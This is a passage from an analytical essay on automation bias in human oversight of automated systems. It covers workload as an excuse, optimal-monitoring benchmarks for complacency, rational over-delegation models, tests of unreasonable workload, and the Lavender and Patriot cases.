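Calling workload a "mediator" conceals whether it causes the bias. A long queue might lead the reviewer to adopt a shortcut, which then leads her to approve the wrong refusal. In that case, the workload causes the bias, and her error is an instance of it. Or the queue might lead her to approve the refusal without any change in how she makes decisions, because her shift ended before she reached the file. The workload is then a separate cause of the same error. Both explanations predict that people will follow wrong advice more often when they are busy, and a review could reasonably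 call workload a mediator in either case.

Some authors describe how workload can lead to automation bias. For example, *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, a 2023 paper on AI in clinical decisions, links limited working memory and higher cognitive load to greater uncertainty, and greater uncertainty to more automation bias. This makes sense for a doctor who has looked at a case and cannot decide. It applies less well to the reviewer, who has not considered the claim for long enough to be uncertain about it.

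One study discussed in Goddard's thesis separates the explanations better. Prinzel (2005) found that the relationship between perceived workload and complacency errors depended on people's complacency potential. Goddard describes this potential as a mediator but also as intrinsic to the person. If it is intrinsic, the workload in an experiment is unlikely to have created it, and the potential more likely affected how people responded to being busy. That still counts against a pure overload explanation, because complacency potential should have made little difference if people had simply run out of time. At least some errors made under load therefore seem to involve a tendency to rely on automation, and these are the strongest candidates for automation bias.

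The effect of workload is not uniform. Goddard says only that researchers have "posited" that higher workloads increase reliance, and she reports a 2007 study by Xu in which people performed better on more difficult trials, possibly because they became less complacent and inspected the data more closely. Difficulty is not quite the same as workload, since a hard case can hold someone's attention better than a long queue of routine claims. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every additional demand leads people to take shortcuts.

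### Whether exclusion empties the concept

Researchers developed the idea of automation bias to explain the errors of busy pilots. If operators usually have a lot to do, a concept that leaves out errors caused by workload may have little use outside the laboratory. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* describes divided attention and the resulting workload as an "underlying cause of automation use error in many workplace environments". PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* suggests that people's preference for the least effort probably plays a greater role under heavier workloads and time pressure, which it calls "common phenomena in healthcare".

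Jovchevski and colleagues can reasonably reply that they exclude only errors due to an *unreasonable* workload. A reviewer with 70 claims has a hard day, but she can check them all, so her errors still count. Heavy workloads are common, but that doesn't show that impossible ones are. To know how many errors the exclusion would remove, we would need figures on how long operators' queues are and how long each check takes.

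Automation bias also occurs when people have only one task. Jovchevski and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's review for evidence from tasks such as interpreting heart tracings and looking for cancer on scans. These cases would remain even if we excluded every error that arose from doing several tasks at once. But a single task, such as reading a difficult scan, can still be demanding, and in Romeo and Conti's account of the same review, automation bias is more closely associated with cognitive load than with multitasking.

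The exclusion therefore still lets some errors count as automation bias, but in particular workplaces it could leave none. If the insurer raised its quota from 70 claims to 400, more wrong refusals would get through, yet the number counted as automation bias might fall to zero because the workload would excuse them all. Jovchevski and colleagues could answer that the errors have only moved to another category, where the insurer is responsible for them. That answer is reasonable if somebody records that category too, but a safety researcher who looked only for automation bias would see an improvement.

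Much of this problem comes from excusing every error made on an overloaded shift, even those of a reviewer who opens no files. A narrower exclusion would cover only the errors that proper checking could not have prevented. Many errors at the insurer would still count as automation bias, but to apply this exclusion we would first need to know what counts as proper checking when a reviewer has time for only one file in five.

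## The case for judging operators against the best they could have done

A reviewer who has time for only one file in five can still use that time well or badly. On a third position, therefore, only her shortfall from the best anyone could have done under the same load counts as automation bias. The insurer's reviewer could have opened 80 files but opened none, so her shortfall is 80. Her colleague opened 80 and has no shortfall, even though 320 claims went unchecked.

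The idea comes from research on automation complacency. In 2000 Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people supervise machines, and Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer, argued that a missed failure does not prove that an operator was complacent. Someone with several things to watch cannot look at all of them at once, so even perfect monitoring will miss some failures. To prove complacency, researchers would have to show that the operator looked at the automated system less often than an optimal observer would have. Moray developed the argument further in 2003.

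### Complacent, eutactic and sceptical operators

Moray and Inagaki call an operator complacent if she checks less often than the optimal observer, eutactic (from the Greek for "well ordered") if she checks about as often, and sceptical if she checks more often.

Being sceptical in this sense is also a fault. A pilot who never takes her eyes off the autopilot display will catch its failures, but she may miss a radio call. At the insurer, a sceptical reviewer might spend half an hour on each file when six minutes would be enough, and review 16 files instead of 80. Her supervisor might think she is the most careful person in the office, but she would let through more mistakes than her colleague.

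Under this definition, researchers need more than a count of misses to measure complacency. They need to know where operators looked or which files they opened, and have a figure for what the best operator would have done. Bahner and colleagues later designed an experiment around such a comparison. The idea also appears in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Staley, McKenna and colleagues, 2019), which describes complacency as "sub-optimal monitoring of automation performance".

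### How often an optimal observer would look

Moray and Inagaki proposed using the sampling theorem, a result from communications engineering, to work out how often operators need to check an instrument. If a quantity never fluctuates faster than *W* cycles per minute (its bandwidth), someone who reads it slightly more than 2*W* times a minute has enough information to reconstruct what it did between readings. The psychologist John Senders had used the same theorem in the 1960s to predict how often people look at each dial on a panel.

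For example, if a boiler's temperature never rises and falls faster than once every ten minutes, its bandwidth is 0.1 cycles per minute and the operator needs a reading about every five minutes. She is complacent if she looks every 20 minutes and sceptical if she looks every 30 seconds. But she may have more instruments than she can watch. If ten gauges each need four two-second looks a minute, she would need 80 seconds of looking per minute, so even the best operator would have to neglect some gauges.

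However, real equipment seldom has a known bandwidth. The boiler's temperature may drift slowly for months and then jump when a valve bursts, and the jump contains faster fluctuations than any the operator could have planned for. Some faults also leave little time to react. An operator who looks at a gauge every 20 seconds will miss about half of the faults that last ten seconds, even if looking that often is enough to follow the gauge's normal movements.

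The theorem also concerns reconstructing a whole signal, while the operator only needs to know whether the temperature is becoming dangerous. If it was well within the safe range a minute ago, she can probably wait, but if it was close to the limit, she should look again soon. Researchers have extended the theory to allow for this by making the time until the next look depend on the last reading.

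Even the extended theory is of little use for the insurer's queue. Claims are separate cases, so they have no signal bandwidth, and reading one tells the reviewer little about the next. She still needs a benchmark, but it has to be based on how long checks take and the mistakes they are likely to find.

### The cost of looking

An operator who looks at one task has less time for the others. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, accounted for this by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks in a flight simulation, one of which was automated. The best strategy is the one with the lowest penalty.

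They applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, apparently one in which 24 people kept an aircraft on target with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks and watched four engine gauges. The automation corrected most gauge faults, and people had ten seconds to correct each fault it missed. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. For six participants, the automation corrected 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block. These six missed more of the remaining faults than the other groups did, and they looked at the gauges less often.

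The model partly supports reading this as ordinary complacency, since people with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that this did not fit complacency, presumably because complacent people should monitor less well as they get used to a reliable system.

Their conclusion depends on what complacency means. Improvement over time is good evidence against complacency if the word means growing too comfortable. But Moray and Inagaki proposed that it means checking less than an optimal observer would, and by that definition someone can be complacent in the first half-hour and less so in the second. The participants may just have been learning how to divide their attention. Participants' trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups either, but with six people in each group,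 the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

More surprisingly, the best strategy in the model was the same however reliable the automation was. We would normally expect people to check a system less if it rarely fails. A check is worth making when the chance of finding a mistake, multiplied by the harm that catching it would prevent, outweighs the time and effort of checking, and that chance falls as reliability rises.

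The software's reliability matters less when the operator has no other work to do. If the insurer's reviewer has no other duties, she should spend all 480 minutes checking, whether the software makes two mistakes a day or 20. If she also answers calls from patients, she should probably check less as the software improves. The result may therefore not hold in every workplace.

### A queue of 120 cases

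Suppose a reviewer has 120 cases to approve in a 480-minute shift. A check takes ten minutes and always reveals any mistake, so she can check 48 of them. Six of the software's recommendations are wrong, and she can't tell in advance which cases are riskier.

Consider an operator who has 120 cases to review, six of which contain mistakes, and time to check only 48. If she checks 48 at random, she catches 2.4 mistakes on average and misses 3.6, even though she has used all her time well. If she instead checks only 20 and approves the rest unread, she catches one on average and misses five. Of those five, 3.6 are due to the workload, since she would have missed that many at her best, and the other 1.4 are due to under-checking.

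Under this method, the share of errors attributed to workload rises gradually, whereas excluding every error once the work no longer fits into a shift would let one extra claim exclude them all. The insurer's reviewer has time for 80 checks but makes only ten. If she receives 80 claims, she misses 87.5% of the mistakes, all through under-checking. With 81 claims, she misses about 86% through under-checking and about 1% because of the load. With 400, she misses 17.5% through under-checking and 80% because of the load.

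These figures are averages, and luck matters a lot on any one day. A reviewer who checks 48 of the 120 cases has about a 4% chance of catching none of the mistakes, while one who checks only 20 has about a one in four chance of catching two or more. A manager can learn much more from the number of files each reviewer opened than from one day's misses, which supports Moray and Inagaki's approach.

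The averages also aren't enough to classify a particular mistake. Suppose a patient's claim was among the 100 that the reviewer left unopened when she checked only 20. If she had used her whole shift, she would have opened 28 of those 100, so there is a 28% chance that she would have reached this one. That may be enough for a researcher comparing reviewers, but probably not for the patient.

A reviewer's shortfall can reflect a poor choice of cases as well as reliance on the software. Suppose the software displays a confidence score, and four of the six mistakes are among its 48 least confident recommendations. If she checked those 48, she would catch four mistakes and miss two. If she ignored the scores and checked 48 at random, she would miss 3.6 on average, so 1.6 of her misses would come from choosing cases poorly. It would be odd to call this automation bias, since she spent the whole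 shift checking.

The benchmark must depend on what the reviewer could have known at the time. With hindsight, the best choice of 48 files includes all six mistakes, so her workload would never excuse missing one. She can fairly be expected to use a confidence score on her screen, but not a pattern in the software's mistakes that an auditor discovers a year later.

The best strategy may be to skip full checks. She could skim all 120 files in 480 minutes by spending four minutes on each. If skimming reveals half of the mistakes, she would catch three, compared with 2.4 if she used full ten-minute checks. Yet a manager who counted only full checks would record none and conclude that she had relied entirely on the software. To set a fair benchmark, an employer would need to know how many mistakes people find with different amounts of checking.

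### Rational people who skip checks

Some recent models also compare people with an optimum, but that optimum is what is best for the worker. In these models, workers can rely on AI too much without misjudging their own interests.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out her own. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right and *h* the probability that she would be right by herself. She gains *r* for a correct answer, loses *f* for a wrong one, and pays an effort cost of *e* if she works it out. She does best for herself by accepting the AI's answer whenever

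*a* ≥ *h* − *e* / (*r* + *f*).

If working out the answer herself took no effort, an operator would accept the AI's answer only when the AI was at least as likely as she was to be right. Any effort lowers that threshold. Suppose she gains 10 pence for a correct answer, loses 10 pence for a wrong one, and would give up 3 pence to avoid the effort. The threshold then falls by 3/20, or 0.15. If she would be right 90% of the time, she should accept advice from any AI that is right at least 75% of the time. This is not overtrust, because she may know that the AI is less accurate than she is.

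Holstein and colleagues suggest paying people a bonus for correct answers that they work out themselves. A bonus of *e*/*h*, about 3.3 pence in their study, would exactly offset the effort. They tested the idea on 180 people who classified 30 distorted images under one of three pay schemes. Offering a bonus only for images the AI was unsure about reduced overreliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI. Offering a smaller bonus for every image led some people to pursue the bonus in ways that reduced accuracy.

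Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, add a choice about how carefully to check. Their worker decides what share *d* of her tasks to give to the AI and how much effort *s* to spend on verification. In slightly simplified notation, she maximises

*U* = *b* × *p* − *l* × (1 − *p*) − *cost*,

where *b* is her benefit from a success, *l* is her loss from a failure and *p* is the probability of success. That probability is

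*p* = (1 − *d*) × *h* + *d* × *a* + *d* × (1 − *a*) × *q*(*s*) × *h*,

where *q*(*s*) is her chance of catching an AI mistake. The formula adds together the tasks that she does correctly herself, the tasks that the AI gets right, and the AI's mistakes that she catches and then corrects. Her costs come from the tasks she does herself, from checking the AI's work and from redoing tasks when she finds a mistake.

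In an extension of the model, the worker also has limited time or attention. Her choice must satisfy

(1 − *d*) × *m* + *d* × *v*(*s*) ≤ *k*,

where *m* is the cost of doing a task herself, *v*(*s*) is the cost of checking one and *k* is her capacity. If *m* is greater than *k*, she cannot do all the work herself. Huang and colleagues find that some workers who would otherwise avoid the AI then use it without checking. They call this a "feasibility-driven" form of rational over-delegation.

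The paper's default values show how different causes can lead to the same behaviour. A worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. She succeeds 75% of the time by herself, while the AI succeeds 65% of the time and costs nothing to use. Suppose that she is so bad at spotting the AI's mistakes that checking is not worth her effort. These values give the following results:

| The worker's situation | Value to her of doing a task herself | Value to her of delegating it unchecked | What she does |
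|---|---|---|---|
| Doing a task costs her 2 | 2.5 | 3.1 | Delegates everything |
| Doing a task costs her 1, but her capacity is only 0.6 | 3.5 | 3.1 | Delegates 40%, the least she can |
| Doing a task costs her 1, and she believes the AI succeeds 70% of the time | 3.5 | 3.8, in her opinion | Delegates everything |

An employer who saw only that work had gone unchecked could not tell whether the worker wanted to save effort, lacked capacity or overtrusted the AI. Even a large difference in behaviour between two workers might mislead the employer, because the one who never checks need not be much less conscientious. In the model, someone slightly better at spotting mistakes may check the AI's output, while someone slightly worse delegates everything unchecked.

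Huang and colleagues emphasise that their results do not require any behavioural bias. The behaviour they model can still be called automation bias, because Mosier and Skitka explained automation bias in much the same way, by people's wish to save mental effort, and the models express that explanation mathematically. The worker in these models has done nothing wrong by the standard of her own interests, but she falls short in a predictable direction when the standard is catching the AI's mistakes.

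### Limits and preferences

If the person in the first model hated effort so much that working out an answer cost her 18 pence instead of 3, the threshold for accepting the AI's answer would fall to 0.9 − 18/20, or zero. She should then accept advice even from an AI that is never right. Including a private dislike of effort in the calculation makes almost any neglect rational. A reviewer who hates opening files would meet her own benchmark by opening none, and a guard who would rather sleep would count as eutactic while asleep.

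An economist could reply that we can measure how much people dislike effort, for example by finding out how much they need to be paid to exert it. Such measurements let us test the models as predictions of behaviour, but they don't make the models a suitable standard for judging it. Knowing exactly how much a reviewer dislikes reading files would help explain why she skipped them, but it wouldn't show that she did the best she could.

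The benchmark should therefore include limits imposed on the operator, such as the length of the shift, the number of cases, the speed of the computer system and her other duties, but not her reluctance to spend effort. The worker whose capacity is 0.6 has an excuse for the 40% of tasks that she has to delegate. The worker who delegates everything because each task takes her 2 units of effort has no such excuse, unless that figure also reflects a shortage of time.

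The models do not make this distinction clearly. Huang and colleagues use the same quantities, *m* and *v*(*s*), for both what the worker would like to avoid and what uses up her capacity. Holstein and colleagues gave participants five minutes for the 30 images, about ten seconds each, "to simulate effort constraints". But participants could not extend the time limit, whereas people can choose to make more effort. Because the limit was the same under every pay scheme, the drop in overreliance suggests that people had relied on the AI partly by choice.

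The capacity limit in Huang and colleagues' model also leaves out the time it takes to redo a task after finding a mistake. This matters for the operators in Jovchevski and colleagues' footnote, who have found contrary evidence but have no time to act on it. A fair benchmark has to allow time for corrections as well as checks. If the reviewer of 120 cases needs another 20 minutes to correct each mistake she finds, she cannot complete 48 checks on an average day.

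Fatigue is harder to classify. After six hours of reading files, concentrating is both unpleasant and less effective. A reasonable rule would lower the benchmark only by the decline that a competent person who started the shift rested would suffer by that point. Suppose checks take such a person ten minutes each for the first six hours and 15 minutes each for the last two. The benchmark then falls from 48 checks to 44. It would not fall further for a reviewer who got bored early in the shift.

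Rewards can help show whether operators were unable to check more or chose not to. Huang and colleagues consider paying workers directly for verification, where an employer can observe it, and find that more of them check the AI's work. Suppose the reviewer goes from 20 checks to 48 when the insurer pays for them, with no change in her other work. The reward didn't lengthen her shift, so she could have done at least 28 more checks all along. If she stays at 20, we learn less, because the reward may have been too small to change her mind.

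### The worker's benchmark and the institution's

Huang and colleagues also give the institution its own utility function. By default, the institution gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure and bears 30% of the worker's costs. The worker for whom doing a task costs 2 gains 0.6 by delegating it to the AI unchecked, but this lowers the value to the institution from 6.9 to 4.9. She therefore relies on the AI too much by the institution's standard, even though she has made the best choice by her own.

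The insurer's standard fits the idea of automation bias better than the reviewer's own does. The insurer employs her to catch the software's mistakes, so it makes sense to judge her by how many she could have caught. A standard based on her own interests would depend on her pay, how much she enjoys the work and whether anyone is likely to find out about a mistake.

But the institution's interests can be a bad standard too. An insurer saves money when its software wrongly refuses to pay for an operation, unless the patient appeals. If the insurer cares only about profit, its best reviewer might check every recommendation to pay and hardly any recommendation to refuse. She would be eutactic by the insurer's standard, although a patient would have good reason to call her complacent.

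A better benchmark would start from the purpose of the review and give more weight to mistakes that do more harm. The insurer would set the limits on the reviewer's time but would not decide which mistakes matter. Weighting mistakes by harm requires a moral judgment about how to weigh a refused operation against many small errors. The 120-case example avoids that judgment by assuming all six mistakes are equally bad.

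### Is complacency a folk model?

Moray and Inagaki also had a moral reason for wanting a benchmark. In a passage quoted by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance in its article *Complacency*, they object that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator, when it "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Unless someone has worked out what a good operator would have done, investigators can easily use the word "complacent" to blame the one who was there.

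In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) object more broadly to folk models, which are everyday explanations that researchers treat as scientific. Complacency is their main example. Their first objection is that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things that can be measured. If "complacent" only means that the reviewer failed to check, it cannot explain why she failed to.

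They also argue that folk models cannot be falsified. An investigator can infer that an operator was complacent because she missed a failure, and then use her complacency to explain the miss. No observation could count against this explanation. Finally, they say that people easily extend folk models to situations the models were never meant to cover.

Accident reports give some support to these complaints. According to Aerossurance, Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch analysed accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005, and its most common classification was "complacency and over familiarity", which appeared in 75% of them. In one near miss near Doncaster in 2015, the whole team agreed that complacency had been a factor. They had walked back along the line earlier that day without stopping the trains, nothing had gone wrong, and they assumed it would be safe again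 after lunch. Those details explain the decision much better than the word "complacency" does. The workers were also not monitoring an automated system.

Dekker and Hollnagel recommend studying characteristics of performance instead of uncertain states of mind. In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended three other concepts criticised as folk models: situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that many experiments support these concepts, that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, and that the concepts are distinct from performance and can be falsified.

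The reply is a good defence of workload, which researchers can vary in an experiment and measure separately from errors. It gives less support to complacency, which is not one of the three concepts it defends. Someone could accept everything in the reply and still think investigators use "complacency" as an empty label.

Moray and Inagaki's benchmark is a better answer because it lets evidence refute a charge of complacency. If a reviewer could check 48 cases and did, she was not complacent, even if she missed all six mistakes. The benchmark is also close to what Dekker and Hollnagel recommend, since it relies on what people do, not on guesses about what they were thinking.

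For the same reason, the benchmark cannot show why someone checked too little. The reviewer who opened 20 files instead of 48 may have let the software replace the other 28 checks, or she may have spent the afternoon on the phone to a friend. Only the first would be automation bias. On this view, automation bias can therefore explain at most the 1.4 mistakes attributed to under-checking. To know how much of that figure it does explain, we would need other evidence, such as how many files she opens when she has no software to rely on.

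## When a workload is unreasonable, and who answers for the error

Jovchevski and colleagues need to say where a heavy workload becomes an unreasonable one, because their exclusion depends on the word "unreasonable". Dividing errors by degree, as in the example with 120 cases, avoids that question. A workload might be unreasonable because it takes more time than the operator has, because a competent operator would fail the same checks, or because it breaches a professional or legal standard. These tests often give the same result in extreme cases, but they give different results in more ordinary ones.

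### Time required and time available

The simplest test divides the time the work requires by the time available:

*R* = *n* × *c* / *T*

A workload is unreasonable if *R* = *nc*/*T* is greater than 1, where *n* is the number of claims, *c* is the minutes each check takes and *T* is the minutes in the shift. The insurer's reviewer has 400 claims, so *R* is 5. With 70 claims, it would be 0.875.

Engineers have estimated the workload of air traffic controllers in a similar way. The Transportation Research Board's *Task Load Model* describes a model that simulates air traffic from flight records, counts the tasks it creates for the lead controller and gives each task a duration. The model includes nine tasks, which its developers said were about 90% of the tasks the controller performs. If those nine tasks fill 95% of a controller's time and the others take a proportional share, the full workload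 takes about 106% of the time available.

The National Academies call comparisons of this kind "relatively simplistic" and point out that they rest on assumptions about the operator. One is how long a check takes. A new reviewer who needs eight minutes per file would have an *R* of about 1.17 with 70 claims, while her experienced colleague could finish them with an hour to spare.

The insurer could also declare that 72 seconds is enough for a proper check. *R* would then be 1 for 400 claims, and no reviewer would count as overloaded. To prevent this, *c* has to be the time needed to find the mistakes the review is supposed to catch, and someone other than the insurer may have to measure it.

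### What a red line measures

People can also run out of attention before they run out of time. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use "red line" for the point where a task's demands exceed a person's mental capacity. Performance breaks down above that line. Wickens's *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* describes the region below it as ideal, because workers there still have some capacity for unexpected events.

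Wickens also describes a simple model for predicting how badly two tasks will interfere with each other. Each task gets a difficulty score from 0 to 2, and the pair gets up to 4 more points if the tasks compete for the same mental resources, such as when both require reading. Researchers tested a version of the model in a driving simulator, with three kinds of road and three ways of presenting a second task. The model accounted for 98% of the variation in how drivers responded to hazards. It predicted lane-keeping poorly, partly because drivers protected their steering at the expense of other tasks.

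These results are impressive, but Wickens warns that such models predict differences between conditions, not which level of performance is acceptable. He lists the lack of a single scale of demand on which to place the red line as one of the field's unsolved problems. Thirteen years later, Young's *In search of the redline* (2021) still called the red lines "elusive" and found no real consensus about what mental workload is.

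Even an exact red line would only mark where performance starts to fail. Whether a workload is unreasonable depends on what one person may ask of another. After a train crash, a hospital may reasonably ask its doctors to treat more patients than they can treat well. An insurer that fills 99% of its reviewers' time every day keeps them below the line, but this seems unreasonable because it leaves them almost no time for a complicated file.

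### Comparison with a competent operator

It may be easier to imagine a competent colleague in the reviewer's place, with the same queue, screen and hours. If the colleague would have made the same error, we blame the workload. This comparison can include interruptions, tiredness and a slow computer, which are hard to put into a ratio.

Even competent people often show automation bias. In Skitka's study, students with an automated monitor often missed the events it failed to announce, while students without it managed the same workload almost perfectly. If everyone at an insurer has approved claims unread for years, judging each employee by what colleagues usually do would excuse the whole office.

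The comparison therefore has to be with what a competent colleague *could* have done by checking properly. This makes it similar to the attention benchmark, which also gives only a chance that a good operator would have opened a particular file. Someone would still have to decide how high that chance must be before the reviewer, who opened no files, should answer for this refusal.

Experience also complicates the comparison. HSE's *Human factors*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes that experienced operators may have strategies for coping with high demands that newer staff lack. It would be unfair to judge a reviewer in her first month against one with ten years' experience, particularly if the insurer gave them the same quota.

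### A professional or legal limit

Some jobs have public limits, such as the number of hours an airline pilot may fly. With such a limit, an employer can tell that it has assigned too much work before anyone gets hurt.

Most standards are less exact. HSE advises employers to assess workload in emergencies as well as in normal conditions, to consider moving tasks between people or shifts, and to analyse what staff have to do, when, and with what information. An insurer that set the workload at 400 claims because that was how many it had to process has ignored this sort of advice. But a reviewer can't tell from the advice whether 90 would have been too many.

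International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, similarly requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, including checking that targets are military. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch accepts that what is feasible depends on the circumstances, but argues that an army can't create time pressure through its own choice of AI and then use that pressure as an excuse. It also calls on states to keep the speed and scale of these systems within the "cognitive capacities of users". That is close to a legal limit, although no one has yet said where it would be.

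A legal limit on workload is awkward in a psychological definition. Suppose a government raises the maximum for claims reviewers from 80 claims a day to 400. A reviewer with 300 claims a day would go from an unreasonable workload to a reasonable one overnight, and her errors might then count as automation bias even though she works the same way. Such a definition is tolerable for deciding who pays compensation, but it would be of little use to a psychologist studying her.

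### Where the tests disagree

A reviewer might choose her own workload. Suppose the insurer pays by the claim, with no limit, and she takes 400. *R* is still 5, and a competent colleague with 400 claims would fail too, but a competent colleague wouldn't have taken that many. It seems right to blame the reviewer, although her mistake was taking the claims that morning, not leaving the surgeon's letter unread later. She could be at fault for an overload error, much as a driver who set off exhausted is at fault for falling asleep. Human Rights Watch applies the same reasoning to armies, but that reasoning doesn't apply to an analyst whose commanders set the pace.

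A brief peak causes a different problem. Suppose the reviewer gets only 70 claims, but 50 of them arrive in the last hour and she has to decide them before she leaves. *R* is 0.875 over the whole shift but 5 in the last hour. The shorter period is the right one to use, because she could not have started on those 50 claims earlier. If the insurer would have let her leave them until the morning, the longer period is better. HSE's advice to spread work over a shift suggests a remedy that requires no extra staff.

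The insurer's original reviewer has time for some checks but not all, and in her case the ratio can mislead. Suppose that 60 of her 400 claims are for operations the software recommends refusing, and the screen shows which ones. She could check all 60 in 360 minutes. A competent reviewer would probably start with them, because those patients have the most to lose. She would then easily have had time to read the letter, even though *R* is 5, so the workload is a poor excuse for missing it, though a much better one for missing a mistake in a small claim for bandages.

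Finally, an operator might be able to refuse or pass the decision on. If the reviewer's screen has a button marked "not checked, send to supervisor", she can press it in a second. The workload makes it impossible to check every claim, but it doesn't make her approve the ones she hasn't checked. If she approves them because she doesn't think to question the software, that looks like automation bias. If she approves them because the last person who pressed the button lost her job, that looks more like the institutional pressure that Jovchevski and colleagues exclude for other reasons.

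The comparison with what a competent operator could have done works best here, provided that it includes choosing which cases to check and passing on the rest. The ratio is still useful evidence. An *R* of 5 proves that some checks had to go undone, but it doesn't show whether a particular check had to.

### Lavender

These details matter in the dispute over Lavender, a system used by the Israeli army. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The version republished by Green Social Thought reported that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, and that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

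One officer told Abraham that before authorising a bombing, they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm that the person was male. According to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), the army did not require officers to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone, or to look at the raw intelligence. An officer quoted in The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* said they handled dozens of targets a day this way and had "zero added-value as a human".

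These accounts come from unnamed sources. Abraham's investigation also reported that the system made errors in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and checking that a target was male would have caught few of those mistakes.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute the story. In a statement quoted in International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, they denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives and said their information systems are tools to help analysts. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE says a basic principle of the IDF is that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force.

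Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, treats what happened as automation bias, which he describes as an "impulsive deference" to a machine's calculation of what counts as a target. He expects operators to defer more when they are short of time. He mainly disputes the claim that a human in the loop keeps such systems under control, which he calls a "convenient fallacy", and argues that AI gives armies an alibi for killing on a huge scale.

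Jovchevski and colleagues cite Downey and disagree. They say automation bias cannot explain the deaths, to the extent that it is unreasonable to suppose the operators had time to verify a target or act on what they found. Jovchevski and colleagues instead call the killings "wrongful use or malicious misuse" of the system.

We can't infer from the 20 seconds officers spent on each target that they had no time to spend longer. If "dozens" means 50 targets a day, approving them all at that pace takes less than 17 minutes. An officer with an eight-hour day and no other duties could have spent more than nine minutes on each. Most officers surely had other duties, and some strikes may have been urgent, which would have left them less time.

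The public accounts don't settle the matter. A list of up to 37,000 names suggests overload, at least if officers had to get through it quickly. But the IDF said in its public statement on Lavender that analysts have to examine targets independently, which implies that they had time to do so. Officers reportedly weren't required to check thoroughly, which suggests a third explanation, that they were following a policy. They may have had time for more checks but made few because their commanders didn't ask for them.

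Jovchevski and colleagues' conclusion also doesn't follow from overload alone. Bad planning can make a workload unreasonable without malice or even misuse. And misuse doesn't rule out automation bias, since a commander who wants quick approvals could misuse the system by relying on officers' tendency to accept its recommendations.

Overload would change the remedy. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that Lavender's list could have been a useful starting point if the IDF had employed enough analysts to investigate each of the 37,000 names. If each investigation took half an hour, the total would be 18,500 hours, or about 23 eight-hour days for 100 analysts. That is a lot of work, but not an impossible amount for an army. Approving the same names in 20 seconds each would take one analyst about 26 eight-hour days.

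### The Patriot shootdowns

Writers on automation bias disagree much less about an older military example, the Patriot missile system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for enemy threats and shot them down, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing Cummings's 2004 paper, report that the operators complied with the system's classification even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong.

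The operators had little time. Kahn and colleagues quote US Army guidance from 2002, which warned that decisions about engaging ballistic missiles and the time to make them are "very limited". The guidance made automatic engagement the default. But in some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack.

The Patriot shootdowns are a problem for the exclusion. Jovchevski and colleagues use them to show how much harm automation bias can do, but if a lack of time can take an error out of that category, perhaps the shootdowns should be outside it as well. Their best answer is that the Patriot operators already had a reason for doubt, because the screen had been wrong earlier. Remembering that takes very little time, unlike investigating a name on a list. The Lavender officers may have known that the system made mistakes in general, but that is a much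 weaker reason to doubt any one target.

That answer works only if the operators could have acted on their doubt, for example by holding fire. Waiting is dangerous when the object on the screen may be a missile heading for the battery. An analyst reviewing a list of suspected militants can usually leave a name unapproved until somebody has checked it. Time pressure is therefore a better excuse for the Patriot operators than for the Lavender officers, at least where the officers were free to wait. Jovchevski and colleagues classify the two cases in roughly the opposite way.

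The Army's choices contributed too. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, blamed a series of human and machine failures and found that the system's displays, software and operating philosophy did not suit the mission. Critics said that Army training relied on "rote drills" instead of practising judgment. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the operators had become biased towards "trusting the system without question". If that is right, the operators were biased, but the people who designed their training bear much of the responsibility.

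Kahn and colleagues contrast Patriot with AEGIS, a similar air defence system that the US Navy uses with more people and more emphasis on human judgment. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, which had AEGIS, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian ships, reported a military aircraft descending. Stress and a heavy workload can evidently cause terrible errors even when operators don't defer to a machine, and having several people involved does not always prevent them.

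### Who answers for the error

Responsibility may not divide neatly by type of error. If it did, a reliance error would be the operator's fault, and the employer would respond with training or a better screen. An overload error would be the fault of whoever set the workload, and the remedy would be more staff or fewer cases.

This is a sensible starting point, but the Patriot case shows why it can't be a rule. The operators' reliance came partly from their training, so their superiors may have to answer for reliance errors as well as overload errors. Conversely, the reviewer who chose to take 400 claims is responsible for her own overload. To assign responsibility, we need to know who could have prevented the error and what they could have been expected to know, which the label only partly shows.

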